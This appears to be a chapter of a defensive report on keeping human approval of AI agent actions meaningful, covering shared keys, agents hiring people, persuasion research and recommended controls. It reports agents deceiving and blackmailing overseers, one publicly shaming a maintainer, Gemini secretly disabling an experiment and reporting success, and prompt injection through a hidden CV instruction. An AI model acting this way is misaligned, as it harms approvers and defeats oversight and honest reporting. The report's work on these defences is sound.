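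Lending a key is easier than building a machine to operate it. Suppose a finance director leaves a key and PIN with an assistant before a two-week trip. The log will record the assistant's approvals as the director's, even though the director is 3,000 miles away. If a second keyholder also lends the assistant a key, the assistant can satisfy a two-person rule alone. If the assistant also runs the accounts agent and sets it up to use both keys, the agent can approve payments without anyone's agreement.

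An approver can also give away authority while keeping the key, by approving whatever a colleague has already approved. In the earlier example, 5.9% of harmful requests got past two people who judged independently. If the second person copies the first person's decision 80% of the time, 20.5% get through, and two approvers provide little more protection than one.

### People who act for an agent

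An agent that needs a person to do a physical task may now be able to hire one. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents search for, book and pay people. According to heise online's *Rent a human*, agents can choose workers by skill or location, and humans also post requests there. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* reports more than 787,000 profiles, though some may not belong to active workers.

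The number of jobs is far smaller. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 981 listings from 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman, and kept the 779 that advertised a real task. Of these, 48.5% asked for physical action and 30.9% asked workers to prove their identity. The sites labelled the requester as a human in 676 listings and as an agent or bot in 72. More than half of the 779 had already been cancelled, and the study did not track whether anyone did the work.

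RentAHuman's labels may undercount agents. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) reports that 32.7% of 303 listings collected in February came through channels meant for software. RentAHuman labelled none of those requesters as agents and nearly all of them as "human". A person may still have been behind any of them, but workers had no reliable way to tell who was hiring them, and they saw only the task, not its purpose.

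A stranger hired this way can supply evidence that a human body acted, but not that an authorized person understood and approved the action. A check that accepts whoever turns up is therefore weak against an agent that can pay someone. A check that requires a named keyholder's device is much stronger, if the organization has someone who knows each new keyholder verify them in person. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) also points out that no legal system recognizes AI agents as persons, so when an agent hires someone and something goes wrong, the worker may be the only human anyone can find to hold responsible.

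### Telling delegation from erosion

Organizations can't run without delegation, and many standing grants are sensible. Five questions help separate a legitimate grant from one that has worn away the check:

1. Is its scope written down?
2. Does it expire?
3. Can someone withdraw it?
4. Does someone review how the agent uses it?
5. Would the person who gave it accept blame for the result?

The table applies them to two invented cases. In one, an accounts manager lets an agent pay 38 known suppliers. In the other, an engineer has allowed a coding agent to run Python without asking, on a laptop that can reach the company's live database.

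| Question | Paying known suppliers | Running Python |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Yes: up to $2,000 an invoice and $15,000 a week | Only in form: the rule names Python, which can do almost anything |
| Expiry | Yes, after 12 weeks | No |
| Withdrawal | Yes, the manager can cancel it by phone | Yes, by deleting the rule |
| Review | No, nobody has the job | No |
| Blame | Yes, for any payment within the limits | Probably not, if the agent deletes the database |

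The payment grant is legitimate except that it includes no review of the payments. If the agent starts paying false invoices within its limits, the company could lose $180,000 before the grant expires. A weekly check that catches the problem would limit the loss to about $15,000. The reviewer should be someone other than the manager, who may not want to find a mistake in their own grant.

The Python rule fails on four of the five questions. The engineer could instead let the agent run one test script that it can't edit, on a machine with no access to the live database, until the project ends.

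The question about blame is the most revealing, but it works better when asked about a specific bad outcome that the grant would permit, because people answer the general version too easily. If the engineer hears "the agent deletes the customer records tonight" and replies "I never allowed that", the rule is broader than the permission they meant to give. The approver should also be able to bear the blame in practice. An assistant who approves a $400,000 payment on a borrowed key can't repay it, and holding them responsible would protect the director more than the company.

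### What works on people who want to delegate

Telling people not to share keys or click "don't ask again" does little when following the rule slows them down every day. The measures below make delegation harder or remove the reason for it. The costs given for them are judgements.

| Measure | What it prevents | Cost in convenience | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring very broad rules | Grants that let the agent run anything | More requests, unless an automated check handles them | Little |
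| Making every grant expire | Permissions that outlast their purpose | About 80 renewals a year for someone with 20 grants that last 90 days | Little |
| A fingerprint reader on the device | Lending the key, or building a machine to press it | Some people's fingers don't scan reliably | Small, if the print never leaves the device |
| Comparing approvals with door records | Use of a key while its owner is away | False alarms for people who work remotely | High, because the employer tracks staff movements |
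| Photographing each approver | Stand-ins | A delay for each approval | High, because the employer keeps a store of faces |
| Giving deputies their own keys | The need to lend one | More people to train and devices to manage | Little |

Anthropic uses the first of these measures. Claude Code suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any code while its automated check is on, and restores them when the user switches to another mode. Anthropic also lists actions that the check should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants one of these must switch modes or run the command personally. These restrictions slow down a user in a hurry, but a determined user can get around them, so the server or bank that carries out a serious action still has to enforce the limit.

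A fingerprint reader helps only if the organization controls whose fingerprints are enrolled, because otherwise the director can add the assistant's. For actions that need two people, devices that make it hard for approvers to hand off their authority on purpose are worth the extra cost.

Making mistakes easy to undo gives people less reason to switch prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a file system that holds an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. In 11 tests with hidden damage, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions for the user. The system can't take back a secret the agent has already read, so it prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files. A tired user could also accept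 all the changes at the end without reading them.

Proof of presence becomes intrusive when the organization keeps asking for more of it. YeckehZaare scored the hiring sites' listings from 0 to 5 by how much they asked workers to reveal or do as proof, and 56.2% scored 4 or 5. Listings commonly asked for photos, video and proof of identity. An employer who distrusts its keyholders could easily demand the same from them. The organization can get most of the protection without keeping a daily record of where people are if it checks each keyholder's identity carefully once, when they register a device, and has the device report only that the fingerprint matched.

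Appointing a deputy is usually the best first step. If the finance director's deputy has a separate key with a $50,000 limit that expires when the director returns, nobody needs to borrow the director's key, and the log shows who approved each payment. A deputy also gives a thief one more person to bribe or deceive, so the deputy needs the same training and test requests as any other approver.

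## When an agent tries to persuade or deceive a keyholder

An agent that can't forge an approval or use someone else's key has to get a keyholder to say yes. It may lie about the action, put pressure on the keyholder or argue well. In experiments, lies worked much better than threats on AI approvers, and people rarely noticed when an attacker had turned their own agent against them. The best defences therefore limit what an agent can say to a keyholder and give the keyholder facts from a source other than the agent.

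### Seven ways to win an approval

| Route | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|
| False description of the action | Agents did this unprompted in real use, such as the OpenAI agent that denied disconnecting a monitor |
| Repeated asking | Agents did this unprompted in real use, by trying another approach after a refusal |
| Threats | One agent publicly attacked a person who refused its work; blackmail by agents appears only in experiments |
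| Invented urgency | Agents exaggerated urgency only in experiments, but human fraudsters do it constantly |
| Flattery or reward | Agents told to persuade an AI reviewer tried to make it like them; there seems to be no documented case of an agent offering a keyholder a reward |
| Honest but one-sided argument | Experiments in which researchers told a model to persuade |
| Impersonation of a colleague | Fraud by people using AI |

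These are documented cases, and some routes are much easier to document than others. People don't file incident reports about slightly one-sided summaries, for example. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that leaving facts out can change a person's decision even if every stated fact is true. Suppose an agent asks to move customer records to a cheaper supplier and lists the savings correctly, but omits the supplier's two recent data breaches. Checking the request for false statements would not reveal the omission.

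### How well AI persuades people

In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Models told to offer facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it.

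A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared models with 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics and could win cash prizes. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate test, the models raised charity donations from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

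The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. A model held to human length and speed only tied with champion debaters who had trained against it. A word limit on an agent's messages would therefore help, but the agent could still argue as well as those debaters. People were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that the other side had lied barely correlated with how many of its claims were false (0.05).

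Changing someone's opinion of a policy is very different from getting them to approve a payment. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment closer to the payment case, in which people earned money for answering quiz questions correctly. Of the 1,242 participants, some took the quiz and others earned money by steering them towards an assigned answer. Quiz takers followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and human persuaders 59.9% of the time. When the assigned answer was wrong, they followed Claude 45.7% of the time and humans 35.4%.

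The model is now two years old. Its influence weakened over the ten questions as people learned it was unreliable. They also couldn't look anything up during the quiz, but a keyholder should always be able to.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured actions in experiments with 14,779 British adults and real petitions. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already agreed with the cause. A keyholder who is already inclined to approve may therefore need little persuasion.

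Signing a petition takes almost no effort, so none of these figures predicts how often an agent could talk a trained keyholder into exporting model weights. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI was more persuasive in some earlier studies and humans were in others, and that context explained much of the difference.

### Whether people notice a deceptive agent

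In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do ordinary tasks with an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. Each person did three of the nine tasks. In one, the agent ranked job candidates after reading a hidden instruction in a CV. In another, it inflated the price of one travel option to promote a competing one.

When participants got a single warning at the start, 8.6% noticed something unusual, and 2.7% could say what had gone wrong. When an alert interrupted them at the suspicious output, 25% noticed something. Technical professionals did no better than other participants. Participants rated the medical task as the most dangerous of the nine, but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it.

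The alerts helped most where checking was easy. In a web search task, the share of people who noticed the attack rose from 9.8% to 50%, but in the travel task it rose only from 7.9% to 15%. Some people who saw the alerts but missed the attack trusted the system more afterward, because they took the warnings as a sign that it was well made. An approval screen covered in warnings could have the same effect on a keyholder.

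The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the smaller differences deserve little weight. The participants were also trying to finish a task rather than judge requests. A keyholder whose only job is to judge requests should do better, as the volunteers in the approval-screen experiment did. But the employee who works with the agent every day, and may vouch for its request, is in much the same position as the people Li and colleagues tested.

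### Lies, arguments and threats compared

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of telling an AI agent to deceive, persuade or threaten an AI approver. In baseline runs, the agent made the request without trying to influence the approver. The requests concerned data protection, computer code and a research report, and each had a flaw that justified refusal.

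| Instruction to the agent | Rise in approvals, all runs | Rise when the agent did as instructed |
|---|---|---|
| Deceive | 31.2 points | 35.5 points |
| Persuade without lying | 18.9 points | 17.7 points |
| Threaten | 5.7 points | 15.0 points |

Some of each increase came from repeated asking, because these agents could continue after a refusal and the agents in the comparison runs could not. The methods also overlapped despite the instructions, since agents told to persuade honestly made a false claim in 57% of runs.

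The approvers usually recognized threats. When they refused after a threat, they named the threat 80% of the time and usually added that it had no bearing on the decision. They were much worse at handling claims they couldn't check. In the code reviews, agents asserted things about the live system that they had no way of knowing, such as which traffic would reach it, and the approvers repeated these claims as fact.

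People may respond to threats quite differently from an AI approver, which has no family or career to protect. The result about unverifiable claims probably generalizes better to people, because a person who can't check a claim has no more evidence to judge it by than a model does.

### Blackmail in tests, and one attack outside them

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes tests from 2025 in which 16 models managed email for a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Nobody told it to threaten him. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and Llama 4 Maverick in none.

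Anthropic designed the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only way for the model to protect its goal. The emails implied that honest argument had failed and that nobody else could step in. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the behaviour disappeared. The rates therefore show what models could do in such a situation, but they are little evidence of how often a real agent would face one.

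*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problem was one of several that Anthropic found when it assessed the Claude 4 models during training. The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since October 2025 had scored zero on this test, after Anthropic trained them on stories in which AI characters in similar situations chose differently and explained why.

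A result of zero is less reassuring when the training resembled the test, but Smith and colleagues' results are consistent with it. Claude Opus 4.6 made threats in only 17 of 2,221 runs, even when told to. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 threatened the approver in nearly every run of the three approval tests.

Newer models have other failings that matter more to a keyholder. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated AI company where managers overruled an agent's objection to an experiment. In 11 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work while presenting it as legitimate. In one of these, it disabled the experiment and reported a routine success. It admitted this only when the project lead asked whether the summary had left out any changes.

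Kimi K2.6 hid an action once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. The researchers were looking for scenarios that produced failures, and Gemini often wrote that it might be in a test, so these rates don't predict behaviour in real work. Even so, the example is another reason not to rely on an agent's own report.

The one well-known case outside the laboratory began in February 2026, when an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a small improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, turned the change down. The agent then published an article attacking him and linked to it in its reply (Willison, 2026). In the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh describes the article as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

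The Decoder reported that the agent's anonymous operator called the project a "social experiment" and said he had neither commissioned the article nor read it before it appeared. Nobody can fully verify his account. If it is true, this case differs from the usual fraud because the agent acted on its own when it put public pressure on a person for refusing a request. Shambaugh was in effect an approver, and the agent could target him because it knew who had refused.

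### When the colleagues on the call are fake

The costliest cases so far are frauds committed by people. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the company's finance chief. The employee suspected fraud, but a video call with the finance chief and several colleagues, all of them convincing fakes, removed those doubts. The employee made 15 transfers worth HK$200 million, about $25 million, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

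The employee's first reaction had been correct. The call changed it because the people who sent the message had also arranged the call. A check that the requester sets up does not independently verify the request, however convincing it looks.

In April 2026, thieves took about $285 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange where any two of five keyholders could approve administrative changes. Drift said the thieves had obtained approvals in advance, probably by misrepresenting what they were for. People posing as a trading firm had spent about six months winning the trust of Drift's staff, and had met some of them in person at conferences. Deception's role is less certain than in the Arup case, because the thieves may also have infected staff members' computers. But the two approvals took effect without a waiting period in which the other three keyholders could have objected.

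### What meeting in a room adds

If Arup had required the employee and the finance chief to meet in the same room, the faked faces and voices would have been useless. Meeting in person is a safeguard only between people who already know each other. Drift's staff met real people who were using false identities, and the meetings did not show who those people worked for.

If phones and laptops stay outside, as in a key ceremony, the agent also can't answer an objection or try a new argument after the first one fails. It loses the advantage that conversation gave the models in the political study.

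Requiring keyholders to be physically present does not correct a false belief they already share. If two keyholders have only the agent's word that a supplier has changed banks, they are likely to make the same mistake. Two keyholders who got their information from the same source should count as one, even if they report to different managers.

### Seven defences, in order

The measures below start with those that work even when the keyholder is tired or trusting. This order is a judgement, and nobody appears to have tested the whole set.

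1. Put every request in the standard form described earlier, with no free text from the agent. File names need care too, because an agent could call a file "approved-by-finance-urgent.pdf". The approval system can replace such names with a neutral label.

2. Allow no private channel between the agent and a keyholder. The agent should not be able to email, message or phone keyholders, or read their mail, where it might find something to use against them. If a keyholder has a question, it goes through a shared log that the other keyholders and the security team can read. Keyholders should report any contact outside it.

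3. Confirm through a contact the keyholder already had. For a request that seems to come from a colleague, the keyholder calls that colleague on a number saved before the request arrived. A number, link or meeting invitation in the request doesn't count.

4. Wait before the action takes effect. A day is a reasonable start for anything that needs two people and isn't an emergency. Persuasion does not wear off that quickly. In the political study, between 36% and 42% of one model's effect remained after a month. The delay is useful because it gives people time to make the call, and gives other keyholders time to object.

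5. Get the facts from a second source that the agent could not have written or influenced, such as the bank, the original contract or a log on another system. Another AI model is a doubtful substitute. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label whether an AI had followed an instruction, and said that the labels would be used in training. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of cases when the right one would have discouraged behaviour it seemed to value, but in only 3.3% when the training effect was reversed.

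6. Give each keyholder a signal for use under threat, such as the second PIN described earlier. It should also cover blackmail, where the keyholder may be more afraid of colleagues finding out than of the blackmailer. The signal should therefore reach one named person who can hold the action without asking why.

7. Make refusal free of penalty, and hide who refused from the agent too. The agent should learn only that the request failed. Shambaugh's name was public, as it has to be in a volunteer project, but a company can answer in the name of a team. Managers should also accept that some refusals will turn out to be wrong.

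For a change to a supplier's bank details, the whole set might require a ten-minute phone call and add a day's delay. It would be far too slow for routine purchases.

### Losing the agent's explanation

Cutting the agent off from keyholders deprives them of useful information. The agent may have just tested the backup that makes a deletion safe, or found that a payment is urgent because a discount ends tonight. Without that information, a keyholder may refuse a good request or approve a bad one without understanding it. Agents also do more and more work that no employee has followed closely, so sometimes only the agent can explain the request.

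The keyholder can get most of the useful explanation without hearing from the agent directly. The agent can explain the request to the employee who assigned the task, who checks the claims and writes the reason in their own words. The approval system attaches the evidence, such as the backup test result. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the best screen used recorded events rather than the agent's own account. Volunteers who saw it answered 81.7% of questions about the requests correctly, compared with 57.1% for those who saw only a short description.

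This moves some of the risk to the employee, whom the agent can still persuade. The keyholder therefore has to check at least one important fact behind the employee's reason against the second source. If only the agent can explain why an action is safe, the keyholder should refuse until someone can check the explanation.
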